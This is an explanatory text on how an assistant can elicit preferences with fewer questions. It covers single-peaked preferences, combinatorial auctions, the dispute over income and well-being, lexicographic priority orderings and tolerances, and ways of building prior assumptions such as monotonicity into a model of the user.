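### Finding the favourite on a line

Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie on a line, one of them is the favourite, and the others get worse the further they are from it on either side. The squared formula is one example, but the two sides need not be symmetrical. Diminishing returns can also create a peak. A tenant may always like more space, but if each extra five square metres adds the same amount to the rent and is worth less to the tenant than the previous five, at some size more space stops being worth the extra rent.

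Take 16 flats, numbered in order of size from 25 to 100 square metres, with rents to match. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, gives a two-stage procedure for finding a person's complete ranking. The first stage is a binary search for the favourite, in which the assistant asks about two neighbours in the middle of the line. If the tenant prefers flat 8 to flat 9, the favourite cannot be flat 9 or anything larger, because flat 9 would then be closer to it than flat 8 and the tenant would have chosen flat 9. Four questions are enough:

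| Question | Answer | Possible favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 8 or flat 9? | 8 | 1 to 8 |
| Flat 4 or flat 5? | 5 | 5 to 8 |
| Flat 6 or flat 7? | 6 | 5 and 6 |
| Flat 5 or flat 6? | 6 | 6 |

The second stage merges the two sides into one ranking. Second place must go to flat 5 or flat 7, because every other flat lies beyond one of them on the same side of flat 6. If the tenant prefers flat 7, third place goes to either flat 5 or flat 8. Each answer fills one more place. Once one side has no flats left, the remaining flats on the other side follow in order, nearest to flat 6 first.

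For *m* options, the two stages together take at most

$$m - 2 + \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$$

questions, which is 18 for the 16 flats. (The brackets mean rounding up.) The number is lower when the favourite is near one end. A tenant who likes the smallest flat best needs only the four search questions, because there is no second side to merge.

The procedure is short because the assumption rules out nearly all rankings. Without it, 16 flats have 16! possible rankings, about 21 trillion. Identifying one takes just over 44 bits, so no method can guarantee finding the right ranking with fewer than 45 comparison questions. In a single-peaked ranking, the lowest-ranked flat must be at one of the two ends of the line. The second-lowest must be at one of the two ends of what remains, and so on until one flat is left. That makes 15 choices between two flats, so there are only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible rankings,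 and identifying one takes 15 bits.

This way of counting suggests another procedure, which is to compare the flats at the two ends of the line, rank the loser last, and repeat with the remaining flats. It always takes exactly 15 questions, three fewer than Conitzer's worst case, but it finds the favourite only at the end. Conitzer's method is better for an assistant that only has to recommend a flat, since it can stop after the first four questions. Finding each person's favourite can also be enough for a group: if an odd number of housemates all have single-peaked preferences on the same line, the median of their favourites beats every other flat in a majority vote.

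### When distances or the order are uncertain

An assistant can ask even fewer questions if it knows that the tenant ranks flats only by how close their size is to an ideal. Someone who prefers 40 square metres to 60 must then have an ideal below 50, the midpoint. Conitzer's method for this case is a binary search over the midpoints of all pairs, which takes at most 2⌈log₂ *m*⌉ questions for *m* options, or eight for 16. The sizes in this example are evenly spaced, so many midpoints coincide and five questions are enough.

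This saving depends on a much stronger assumption, that options equally far above and below the peak are equally good. Conitzer describes a voter who wants a project's budget to be as large as possible without exceeding 500, perhaps because any extra money would come from another project. This voter ranks 500 first, then 499, and so on down to 0, and only then 501. These preferences are single-peaked, but an assistant that measured distance from 500 would treat 501 as almost perfect. Limits on rent often work the same way.

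Sometimes nobody knows the order of the options on the line. Political candidates do not come with numbers attached, and an organiser who imposes an order may seem to be influencing the vote. The first person then costs as much as with no assumption at all, because any ranking is single-peaked on some line. Once the assistant has one complete ranking, Conitzer shows that it can find any later person's ranking with at most 4*m* − 6 questions, in three steps:

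1. It finds the new person's favourite by going through all the options and keeping the best so far.
2. It identifies the options between the two people's favourites. These are the ones that each person prefers to the other's favourite. The two people must rank them in opposite orders, so their relative order requires no further questions.
3. It inserts the remaining options one at a time, in the order in which the first person ranked them. When the new person prefers an inserted option to the one currently in last place, the two must lie on opposite sides of the new favourite, and every option inserted later must rank below the new one. This limits the number of further comparisons.

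This bound grows in proportion to the number of options, *m*, whereas sorting with no assumption about the line takes about *m* log *m* questions. However, Conitzer's bound is lower than that of MergeSort, a standard method of this kind, only for lists of 26 or more options. For 16 options, Conitzer's bound is 58 questions and MergeSort's is 49. In simulations, Conitzer's method took roughly 3*m* questions on average, or about 48 for 16 options, so it offers little for a short list of flats.

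Whether people's preferences are single-peaked depends on the subject. Conitzer knew of no empirical study of how often voters' preferences are single-peaked, and expected the assumption to suit numbers such as budgets better than politicians, who may be left-wing on social issues and right-wing on economic ones. It can also fail for flats, since a tenant might want either a small, cheap flat or one big enough to take in a lodger, but nothing in between. Conitzer (2007), an earlier version of the paper, includes a simple check, which is to ask about each pair of neighbours in the finished ranking. This adds *m* − 1 questions, bringing the total for the 16 flats to at most 33, still well below 45.

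### Bundles and auctions

In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of items, and the auctioneer looks for the division with the highest total value. Twenty items can form more than a million bundles, so bidders cannot value every bundle. In *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, Blum, Jackson and colleagues study how many questions the auctioneer must ask to find the best division.

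The standard assumption is free disposal, which means that bidders can throw away anything they do not want at no cost. A larger bundle is then never worth less than a smaller one inside it. This is monotonicity for bundles, and it excludes target ranges, because surplus items can't do any harm. (A tenant cannot throw away a seventh room.)

Free disposal sometimes makes most questions unnecessary. In one of Blum and colleagues' examples, a collector will pay $100 for a complete set, but no more than $50 if any item is missing. The other bidder will pay at most $50, even for the whole set. Under free disposal, removing items cannot make a bundle worth more, so no split can be worth more than $100 in total, and the collector should get the whole set. With 20 items, the auctioneer can establish this in 22 questions by asking each bidder about the whole set and asking the collector about each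 of the 20 bundles with one item missing.

The auctioneer can also ask fewer questions when one of two bidders wants any one of a few known bundles. There is no point in giving that bidder more than one, because the other bidder may have a use for the rest. The auctioneer only has to ask the other bidder what the remaining items are worth after each bundle is taken out, which takes five questions for five bundles.

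Free disposal alone does not always keep the number of questions small. Blum and colleagues cite a proof that, for arbitrary monotone values, the communication needed to find even an approximately best division can grow exponentially with the number of items, whatever type of question the auctioneer asks. They also construct a difficult case. The items form a square grid, and one bidder is satisfied with any complete row, the other with any complete column. Every row crosses every column, so the auctioneer cannot give one bidder a row and the other a column. Blum and colleagues then toss a coin for each item. The first bidder will also accept the set of all items that came up heads, and the second the set of all items that came up tails. This split is the best division, but almost no question gives the auctioneer any clue to it. With 400 items, the auctioneer should expect to ask more than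 500,000 questions about the value of bundles, although each bidder has only 21 acceptable bundles.

Real bidders are unlikely to have preferences this awkward. Blum and colleagues also cite experiments in which an auctioneer could prove that a division was the best possible after learning only a small fraction of the bidders' preferences.

Prices can replace many questions about individual bundles. Suppose one of two bidders values a bundle at the sum of the values of its items. The auctioneer can ask that bidder for the value of each item, then offer the items to the second bidder at those prices and ask which they would buy. The second bidder buys an item only if it adds more value for them than the first bidder would lose, so this produces the division with the highest total value. The method takes 21 questions for 20 items and works whatever the second bidder's preferences are.

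Diminishing marginal values, the auction version of diminishing returns, make answers about prices more informative. Suppose a council is renting out ten identical parking spaces, and at £40 a month one household asks for two. The second space is worth at least £40 a month to that household, and each additional space is worth at most £40. The council can raise the price until households ask for only ten spaces in total, without learning what anyone would pay for a fourth.

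More generally, Blum and colleagues report that the number of questions grows only as a power of the number of items, not exponentially, when single items can be priced so that the bidders' own choices produce the best division. Diminishing marginal values guarantee that such prices exist when all the items are identical, but not when they differ. Some items also gain value in combination. A left shoe is worth very little without the right one, even to someone who values a second pair of shoes less than the first.

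### A test case: income and well-being

Researchers have studied satiation more closely for money than for anything else, and they still disagree about the shape of the curve relating income to well-being. Kahneman and Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to a daily survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 and reported whether they had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry, sadness or stress the day before. Ladder ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of income, but daily feelings improved only up to about $75,000 a year. People earning more than $120,000 rated their lives 0.23 points higher than people earning $90,000 to $120,000, yet their reported feelings differed by less than one percentage point.

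Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau in well-being. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, and collected 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". The slope of well-being against the logarithm of income was 0.109 below $80,000 and 0.110 above it, so in both ranges people with twice the income reported well-being about 0.08 standard deviations higher on average.

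The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) compared people at different levels of happiness within each income band. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then almost stopped rising. It continued to rise in the middle of the distribution, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below it. The paper attributes the earlier plateau mainly to the yes-or-no questions. High earners averaged 89% of the maximum score for positive feelings, so the survey could identify unhappy people but not distinguish the happy from the very happy.

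Two later reanalyses challenged this reconciliation. Bennedsen (2024), in a paper also called *Income and emotional well-being*, notes that the $100,000 threshold came from the older study and instead estimates it from the data. The best-fitting threshold was around $200,000, and above it happiness was flat for both happy and unhappy people. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, used the same data but did not assume that a threshold existed. The resulting curves did not fit clearly better than a straight line against the logarithm of income, and there was too little data above $200,000 to tell. Only about 9% of the sample reported household incomes of $250,000 or more. The two reanalyses differ mainly in the curve shapes they allow, so more flexible methods are unlikely to settle the matter without more data on high earners.

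Existing data on the rich partly fill this gap. Killingsworth's follow-up, *Money and Happiness* (2024), compares the American sample with two groups of wealthy people from previous studies, one of 49 and the other of 2,129. Average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 for people on low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthiest groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*. But the previous studies did not ask the wealthy how they felt from moment to moment, and Kahneman and Deaton did not find a plateau in how people evaluated their lives. *Money and Happiness* therefore does not contradict the result that started the dispute.

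*Economic development and emotional well-being* measured feelings more directly, using graded questions about several emotions in 33 European countries. It found that emotional well-being rose with economic development, both across countries and within them over time. Stress may follow a different curve. *Higher income is associated with greater life satisfaction, and more stress* (2025) reports that stress becomes more common again above a certain income, and suggests that affluent lifestyles are the reason. If so, a rise in income can improve one part of a person's life while making another worse.

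None of these findings casts doubt on diminishing returns. Even if happiness rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, each extra dollar adds less than the one before. This shape might, however, come from the way people use happiness scales. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) addresses this by using how quickly people answer as evidence of how strongly they feel. Its tests were consistent with extra income adding less happiness at higher incomes, and firmly rejected the opposite pattern. But they compared only three income levels and did not control for other differences between people.

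An assistant could reasonably start by assuming that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. It would then expect a rent increase of £100 a month to matter about five times as much to someone earning £20,000 a year as to someone earning £100,000, before asking either of them anything. This is still a guess, partly because the evidence comes from comparing different people. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that such comparisons do not show what would happen to a person whose income changed. The unhappiest 15% at one income are also different people from the unhappiest 15% at another.

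Assuming a plateau would be harder to defend. Individual plateaus can be hidden in the average, which can still rise smoothly if everyone levels off at a different income. Feelings also differ from preferences. A tenant whose mood would not improve with a higher income would probably still choose the cheaper of two identical flats.

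## Priority orderings

Monotonicity, diminishing returns and satiation each describe one attribute at a time. A priority ordering ranks the attributes against each other, so that a lower one counts only when the higher ones are tied. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. A tenant who puts fire safety first and rent second takes the flat with the better fire-safety grade whatever the rent, and compares rents only when the grades are equal. Written principles for AI raters sometimes rank concerns this way. Assuming a priority ordering can save far more questions than assuming monotonicity, but it is correct for far fewer people.

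### Strict priority and tolerances

Suppose three flats have the same commute and the same number of rooms.

| Flat | Fire-safety grade | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | £1,700 |
| D | 4 | £1,100 |
| E | 3 | £1,000 |

Under a strict priority ordering with fire safety first, any difference in grade decides the choice. The tenant prefers C to D and D to E, whatever the rents. Few people would pay £600 a month for one extra grade, so many models of human choice add a tolerance. This is the largest difference on the higher-priority attribute that still counts as a tie. Psychologists call the result a lexicographic semiorder.

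With a tolerance of one grade, C and D tie on fire safety, so the tenant prefers D, which is cheaper. D and E also tie, so the tenant prefers E, which is cheaper still. But C is two grades safer than E, so the tenant prefers C to E, and the preferences form a cycle.

Transitivity therefore fails, so the assistant loses one of its main ways to ask fewer questions. In the example of the eight flats, it inferred one answer from two others. Here the same inference would wrongly predict that the tenant prefers E to C. The assistant also has nothing to recommend, because for each of the three flats, the tenant prefers one of the others. It could instead consider only the flats within one grade of the safest on offer and recommend the cheapest of those, which is D. But if somebody else rents C, the safest flat left is D, and the recommendation changes to E. It seems odd that the recommendation should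 depend on whether a flat the tenant was not going to take is still available.

### From 8,769 bits to 22

Suppose ten yes-or-no attributes describe each flat, such as whether it has a lift or a balcony, and the assistant knows that "yes" is always better. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible flats. Under strict priority, the order of the attributes determines the ranking of all the flats, and ten attributes have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. The uncertainty, if all possibilities are equally likely, is

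$$\log_2(10!) \approx 21.8 \text{ bits}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \log_2(1024!) \approx 8{,}769 \text{ bits}$$

for an arbitrary ranking of the flats. With at most one bit per answer, an arbitrary ranking can take 8,770 questions or more, but 22 are enough for a priority ordering. Each question sets two attributes against each other, such as a flat with a lift and no balcony against one with a balcony and no lift, and the most efficient way of sorting ten items never needs more than 22 comparisons.

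Most of this saving comes from assuming that some strict order exists. Knowing which attribute comes first saves only another 3.3 bits. Knowing which direction is better for each attribute saves ten bits, but on its own it determines the preferred flat in just 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, or 11%.

Assuming a priority ordering saves many questions because it rules out many rankings. For the eight flats, the additive model allowed 12 rankings without ties, and only six of them are priority orderings. No priority ordering fits the tenant in that example, who liked "near" best of the three features but preferred a flat that was roomy and cheap to one that was only near.

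### Holding the higher attributes equal

If a tenant puts fire safety first, the assistant can predict without asking which of two flats with different fire-safety grades the tenant will choose, however much the rents differ. To learn about a lower-priority attribute, it has to offer the tenant a choice between flats that are equal on every higher-priority one.

Random pairs of flats rarely show how a person ranks the less important attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes in order of priority, the first alone decides half of all pairs. To learn whether the ninth or the tenth ranks higher, the assistant needs two flats that tie on the first eight, with one better on the ninth and the other better on the tenth. Only 256 pairs meet this condition, about one in 2,000.

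Mindolin and Chomicki (2010), in *Preference Elicitation in Prioritized Skyline Queries*, give the example of Mary, who is choosing among five cars, one of which is dominated. If a car's age matters most to her, and make and price matter equally, only the two newest cars remain, a Ford for 40,000 and a BMW for 45,000. Because they are equally old, a question about them reveals how she weighs make against price. A question about the 20,000 Kia would not reveal this, because the Kia is a year older.

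Mindolin and Chomicki also show how to infer the order of the attributes without asking for it. The person marks some options as liked, and the program looks for an order under which no other option beats them. This is fast, but if the person also marks some options as disliked, the order must let some other option beat each of those. The problem then becomes NP-complete, meaning no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases quickly.

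An assistant that always holds higher attributes equal will never discover if the tenant doesn't put fire safety first. It should therefore occasionally ask about a safer flat that costs much more. If the tenant accepts an extra £600 a month for two grades but refuses an extra £1,500, the tenant is trading fire safety against rent. Similar questions can locate a tolerance. With grades from 0 to 5, the smallest decisive difference could be from one to five grades, or no difference might be decisive, and three questions are enough to distinguish these six possibilities.

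### Inferring ordered rewards from comparisons

Real answers are noisy, and the assistant may not know which attributes the person is ranking. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents LORI, a method for this harder case. Earlier methods started from a list of attributes and learned only their order. LORI learns several reward functions (the machine-learning term for utility functions), along with their order and tolerances.

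For each reward function *r*, the chance that option *x* is noticeably better than option *y* is

$$P(x \text{ better on } r_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i\left(r_i(x) - r_i(y) - \varepsilon_i\right)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a handicap. The tolerance *ε* is how far ahead *x* must be to have an even chance of counting as better, and *α* is how consistent the person is. If neither option is noticeably better, they tie, and the next reward function decides. For two reward functions, the chance of choosing *x* is therefore

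$$P(x \text{ over } y) = P(x \text{ better on } r_1) + P(\text{tie on } r_1) \cdot P(x \text{ better on } r_2)$$

Suppose a tenant has *α* = 3 for both attributes, with rent measured in pounds, and tolerances of 1.5 grades and £50. Between C and D, the tenant has an 18% chance of picking C for its extra grade. Otherwise the grades almost always tie, and the tenant picks D because its rent is £600 lower, so D is picked 82% of the time. The same calculation gives an 82% chance of picking E over D and an 82% chance of picking C over E, so the tenant's most likely choices still form a circle.

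Hüyük and colleagues point out that a single reward function cannot produce such a circle. If *x* leads *y* and *y* leads *z*, each by more than the tolerance, then *x* must lead *z* by more than twice the tolerance. A model with one reward function would have to treat part of this tenant's behaviour as error.

Their first test is a simulation of cancer treatment. Chemotherapy shrinks a tumour but also lowers the number of white blood cells. The simulated experts first want the average white-cell count to reach 5, above which they see no further benefit, and then want the tumour to be as small as possible. From 1,000 simulated comparisons, LORI learned to predict new ones with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for a similar method with one reward function. LORI's result varied by about 2.7 percentage points between runs, so the advantage is modest. Hüyük and colleagues then trained treatment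 policies on the inferred rewards. The experts preferred LORI's policy to the clinicians' policy in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 65.7% for the single-reward policy and 75.1% for the best possible one.

The simulated experts followed the same kind of model that LORI fits, so the test shows that LORI can recover a priority ordering when one exists, but it doesn't show that doctors have one. When the experts used a weighted sum instead, allowing for an ordering made little difference to accuracy, with the two methods at 96.9% and 97.0%. In another simulation with ten ordered rewards, including more than seven in the model didn't improve it, because the lowest-priority rewards so rarely affected a choice.

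The second example uses real decisions about liver transplants in the United States in 2019. Whenever a patient received a liver, Hüyük and colleagues counted this as a preference for that patient over everyone else who could have had it. This gave about 2.45 million comparisons among 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers. They described each possible transplant by two attributes: need, which is higher the sooner the patient would die without a transplant, and benefit, the number of days the transplant would add to the patient's life.

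The model with one reward function traded need against benefit at a constant rate, with one day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit. LORI put need first. It estimated that no difference in benefit could outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days, but that benefit mattered when the difference in need was smaller.

The inferred ordering matches the official procedure, which offered livers to patients according to how sick they were and then let doctors decline an offer in the hope of a more suitable organ. The ordering may therefore reflect the order of the procedure's steps rather than anyone's values. Hüyük and colleagues use the example to interpret the policy and do not report which model predicts the allocations better.

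### Asking about must-haves

Priority orderings are one kind of non-compensatory rule, in which a strength in one attribute cannot make up for a weakness in another. Must-haves are a simpler kind. A tenant might refuse to look at any flat with a fire-safety grade below 4 or fewer than two rooms, however cheap it is. In *Active Machine Learning for Consideration Heuristics*, Dzyabura and Hauser (2011) designed a way to choose questions for learning such rules, using cars as the example.

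In this method, the person first puts together a car they would consider buying. People reject most cars, and a rejection reveals only that something about the car is unacceptable. A car the person would consider is much more informative, because everything about it must be acceptable. The software then shows one car at a time and asks whether the person would consider it. It chooses each car to minimize the expected remaining uncertainty about which features are acceptable, which usually means a car with about an even chance of rejection.

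Dzyabura and Hauser first simulated people choosing among products with four attributes at four levels each. Each of the 16 levels is either acceptable or not, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules and 16 bits to learn. The first product settles four levels, which leaves 12 bits. When the answers contained no errors, the method needed about 13 more questions on average, close to the minimum of 12. Nine of its questions were as informative as a standard set of 32 fixed questions or about 40 random ones. With errors, it took 11 questions to match the fixed set, and both recovered only about half of the information.

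They then surveyed 872 Americans who were interested in buying a car. The cars varied in 53 feature levels, which allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ possible rules. Each person judged 29 cars, about half chosen by the method and half drawn according to market share. Each person then judged another 29 cars, which the researchers used to test predictions.

| Questions used | Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
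| Adaptive | Must-haves | 84.8% |
| Market share | Must-haves | 82.7% |
| Market share | Weighted sum | 80.6% |
| Adaptive | Weighted sum | 59.4% |
| None | Predict that people reject every car | 82.0% |

People rejected so many cars that always predicting a rejection was right 82% of the time (last row), which makes the best result less impressive. Must-haves learned from adaptive questions also scored best on an information measure that doesn't reward always predicting a rejection. The 59.4% result shows that answers to questions chosen to suit one model may be of little use if the researcher later switches to another.

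An assistant needs comparisons between acceptable options to learn a person's priority ordering. It cannot learn the ordering by asking which options the person would consider, because someone who checks the brand first and the body type second rejects the same cars as someone who checks them in the opposite order.

A screening rule may not be a preference. In the survey, 77% of people ruled out cars costing $12,000, but Dzyabura and Hauser note that these people might still buy a top-of-the-range Lexus at that price. They ignore $12,000 cars because they expect them to be bad and don't want to waste time checking. An assistant that can check these cars without taking up the person's time should not copy the rule.

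### Do people choose this way?

People seem to use simple rules to shorten a long list. *Consideration-set heuristics*, a review of research in marketing, argues that this is rational when there are many products or features to evaluate. *Essays on modeling and measurement of consumers' decision strategies* reports that rules built from must-haves were better than ten other methods at predicting which satellite navigation devices people would consider.

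It is more doubtful whether people use a priority ordering to choose between two options they have already examined. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, argue that they do when choosing between gambles. According to their theory, people go through up to three steps:

1. They compare the smallest amounts they could win. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, they take the gamble with the better minimum.
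2. Otherwise they compare the chances of getting only the minimum. If these differ by at least ten percentage points, they take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise they take the gamble with the largest prize.

Brandstätter and colleagues found this order by combining background knowledge with one experiment. A gamble with two outcomes has two prizes and two probabilities, which people could consider in 24 orders. The probabilities add up to one, so only three of the four attributes are independent, which leaves six orders. Earlier research suggested that people consider a prize first and especially want to avoid the worst outcome, which left the two orders that start with the minimum prize. To decide between these, they set the minimum prize to zero in every gamble and gave 41 students four choices between gambles, such as a 50% chance of €500 or a 10% chance of €2,500. On average,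 81% chose the gamble with the better chance of winning.

This result is weak evidence for a priority ordering. The two gambles in each pair had almost the same average payoff, so anyone who weighed everything together and disliked risk would also have chosen the safer one.

The priority heuristic does better with the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain 100 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million. Standard expected utility theory does not allow both choices, because the second pair is the first with an 89% chance of 100 million removed from each side. The heuristic predicts both. In the first pair, the minimums differ by 100 million, which is more than a tenth of the largest prize, so it picks the option with the higher minimum. In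 the second, the minimums are equal and the chances of getting nothing are nearly equal, at 89% and 90%, so it picks the gamble with the larger prize.

*Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making* (Birnbaum, 2010) tests families of priority orderings instead of a single order. Suppose someone prefers a 10% chance of $98, and otherwise $20, to an 11% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing. The first gamble is better only in its minimum payoff of $20. If that minimum has top priority, the person must also prefer a 10% chance of $22, and otherwise $20, to a 99% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing. Birnbaum's studies found that people systematically violate this kind of prediction.

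Another of Birnbaum's tests checks whether small advantages add up. Suppose a tenant would reject a flat with a slightly lower rent, and would also reject it with a slightly shorter commute, but would accept it with both. With suitably chosen options, no priority ordering can produce this pattern, yet most people in the studies combined attributes this way. Few people's choices fitted any priority ordering Birnbaum considered.

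Third, Birnbaum found that for most people an attribute can affect a choice even when it is the same in both options, which a priority ordering does not allow. Changing a probability that two gambles share may reverse the preference between them. An assistant that holds fire safety equal should therefore choose a grade typical of the flats on the market, because the answer may differ at another grade.

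Preference circles would be strong evidence for tolerances, and the psychologist Amos Tversky reported some in 1969. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that the finding remained controversial because Tversky's analysis did not allow participants to have different true orders of preference. In Birnbaum's later studies, very few people showed the circle that the priority heuristic predicts.

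Defenders of the heuristic can reply that it covers only difficult choices. Brandstätter and colleagues exclude pairs in which one gamble dominates or the average payoffs are very different, and Birnbaum's choice between about $20 and an almost certain $100 is easy. But people can't tell that a choice is easy without some idea of each gamble's overall value. Excluding easy choices therefore means accepting that a large enough loss on a lower-priority attribute matters. The evidence supports an assistant using must-haves to shorten the list of flats, then assuming that the user will make trade-offs among those that remain.

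Maslow's hierarchy of needs is probably the best-known priority ordering. It puts food and shelter first, then safety, then belonging, and then esteem and self-fulfilment. Tay and Diener (2011) tested this in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, using surveys from 123 countries. Each need was associated with well-being largely independently of whether the others were met. Under a strict ordering, friendship and respect would make little difference to people without enough food. However, these are correlations with well-being rather than choices, and a hungry person may benefit from having friends but still choose food first.

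### A tiny gain against any loss

Under strict priority, the smallest gain on a higher attribute outweighs any loss on the lower ones. Mary, who cares most about the age of a car, has to prefer a 2008 Ford at 40,000 to a 2007 Ford at 30,000. If the seller listed the date of manufacture, she would have to pay the same extra 10,000 for a car that was one day newer.

More precise measurement makes this worse, because it removes ties. Two flats may have the same fire-safety grade, but they almost never have exactly the same annual risk of a fatal fire. A tenant who gave strict priority to that risk would hardly ever compare rent, commute or rooms.

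There are three common ways to soften the rule. The table applies them to flats C, D and E.

| Rule | C or D? | D or E? | C or E? | Best flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | C | D | C | C |
| Tolerance: one grade counts as a tie | D | E | C | None |
| Threshold: grade 4 is safe enough | D | D | C | D |
| Finite weight: one grade is worth £500 a month | D | D | C | D |

A tolerance stops tiny differences from determining the choice, but it can make preferences circular. A threshold avoids this by giving fire safety priority only up to a certain grade, as Hüyük and colleagues' simulated experts did with the white-cell count. Below that grade, however, even a tiny difference in fire safety still determines the choice. The tenant would choose D over a free flat with grade 3, and would do the same if the grades were 3.99 and 4.

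Steep but finite weights have neither problem, and they can reproduce strict priority exactly when there are only a few levels. For ten yes-or-no attributes, the weights 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1 are enough, because each is larger than all the later ones combined. With 53 feature levels, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights would have to be around 10¹⁵, which Dzyabura and Hauser consider unrealistic, but hardly anyone needs strict priority among that many features.

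In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert compared a threshold with a flexible trade-off in an AI system that had to complete a task without causing damage. The threshold made the system satisfy the safety goal before it pursued the task. The system solved the problem faster with the trade-off, which penalised losses much more heavily than it rewarded gains. They tested this on a single toy problem, and they acknowledge that setting the relative scale of different goals is still difficult.

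Some people will object to giving safety any finite weight, because a large enough discount could then justify a dangerous flat. Setting a minimum safety grade, with a finite weight above it, would meet much of this objection, although people may still disagree about which concern should have a minimum.

A finite weight also lets the assistant skip many of the questions it could skip under strict priority. Suppose the assistant knows only that one grade is worth at least £500 a month to the tenant. If rents on the market differ by no more than £400, it doesn't need to ask about any pair of flats that differ only in grade and rent.

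## Building an assumption into the model of the person

Assumptions let an assistant skip some questions, and they also affect how it predicts and interprets the answers to the questions it does ask. It does this with a model of the tenant that includes its background knowledge from the start. The same piece of knowledge can be built into that model in several ways, which differ mainly in how easily the tenant's answers can overturn it.

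### Three versions of "lower rent is better"

A tenant whose employer pays the rent might treat a high rent as a sign of a good building. If two flats differ only in rent, by £100 a month, this tenant would choose the more expensive one. The assistant's model has a rent weight *w*, which is positive if lower rent is better. This weight starts at 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the more expensive flat only a 27% chance of being chosen.

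A hard constraint rules out negative values of *w*. A soft prior makes them improbable. In this example, it gives a probability of 99% to a weight of 1 and 1% to a weight of −1. The third option sets a starting point of *w* = 1, but training can then move *w* anywhere. The table shows the predicted chance that the tenant will take the more expensive flat again after taking it every time so far.

| Encoding | No answers | 1 answer | 5 answers | 10 answers |
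|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 27% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| Soft prior | 27% | 28% | 55% | 73% |
| Starting point | 27% | 35% | 61% | 77% |

The soft prior row uses Bayes' rule. Each choice of the more expensive flat multiplies the odds of a negative weight by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, so odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 2 after five answers. The other two rows use gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. After each answer, the weight falls by half the probability the model had given the cheaper flat. The first answer lowers the weight from 1 to 0.63, and the fourth makes it negative unless a hard constraint stops it at zero.

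With the hard constraint, the assistant can at most conclude that this tenant doesn't care about rent. It may also draw false conclusions about other attributes. If the more expensive flats in its questions are usually also closer to work, it will attribute the tenant's choices to a strong dislike of commuting. But the constraint is useful when the contradictory answers are mistakes, because no number of them can lead the assistant to infer that people like paying more.

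The soft prior hardly reacts to one odd answer but gives way to a consistent pattern, which is usually what an assistant needs. Its strength also has a clear meaning, because 1% is a claim about how many tenants prefer higher rents, which a survey could check. The strength of a starting point depends on technical choices. Larger steps, or several passes through the same answers, would move the weight away from 1 sooner. But a starting point works for models with thousands of weights, where nobody could choose a sensible prior for each one.

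### Writing rules into a neural network

Haddawy, Ha and colleagues (2003), in *Preference Elicitation via Theory Refinement*, use assumptions as a starting point that guides the elicitation without constraining it. Theory refinement means beginning with roughly correct rules and correcting them with data. Their method is KBANN, which Shavlik and Towell pioneered in 1989. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper on the method, describes the aim as using rules and examples to fill the gaps in each other. A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples. The weights normally start at random values, but KBANN sets some of them in advance so that the network follows a list of rules before training.

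Geisler, Ha and Haddawy (2001), in *Modeling User Preferences via Theory Refinement*, applied this to flights described by cost *C*, time *T* and layover *L*, which is 1 if there is a layover and 0 if not. One of their three rules is

$$C_1 < C_2 \ \text{ and } \ T_1 \le T_2 \ \text{ and } \ L_1 \le L_2 \ \Rightarrow \ \text{flight 1 is preferred}$$

The other two rules have the same form, with the strict inequality on time or on the layover. Together, the three rules cover every dominated pair, so they express monotonicity. They also express independence, because they make a lower cost better regardless of flight time or layover. They don't specify trade-offs, such as how much an hour is worth, so the network has to learn those from answers.

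The network receives the attributes of both flights. One layer of units compares them, for example by checking whether *C*₁ is less than *C*₂. The next layer combines these comparisons into rules, and an output unit predicts which flight the user prefers. Every unit has links to every unit in the next layer, but only the links that make up a rule start with high weights.

*Eliciting Utilities by Refining Theories of Monotonicity and Risk* (Restificar, Haddawy and colleagues, 2002), a companion study of medical choices, gave these links a weight of 4. A unit for a rule with three conditions adds 4 for each true condition, subtracts a threshold of 10, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 using the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry formula. Three true conditions give 12 − 10 = 2, for an output of 0.88. Two give 8 − 10 = −2, for an output of 0.12. The unit therefore behaves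 almost like a logical "and", but training can still change it gradually.

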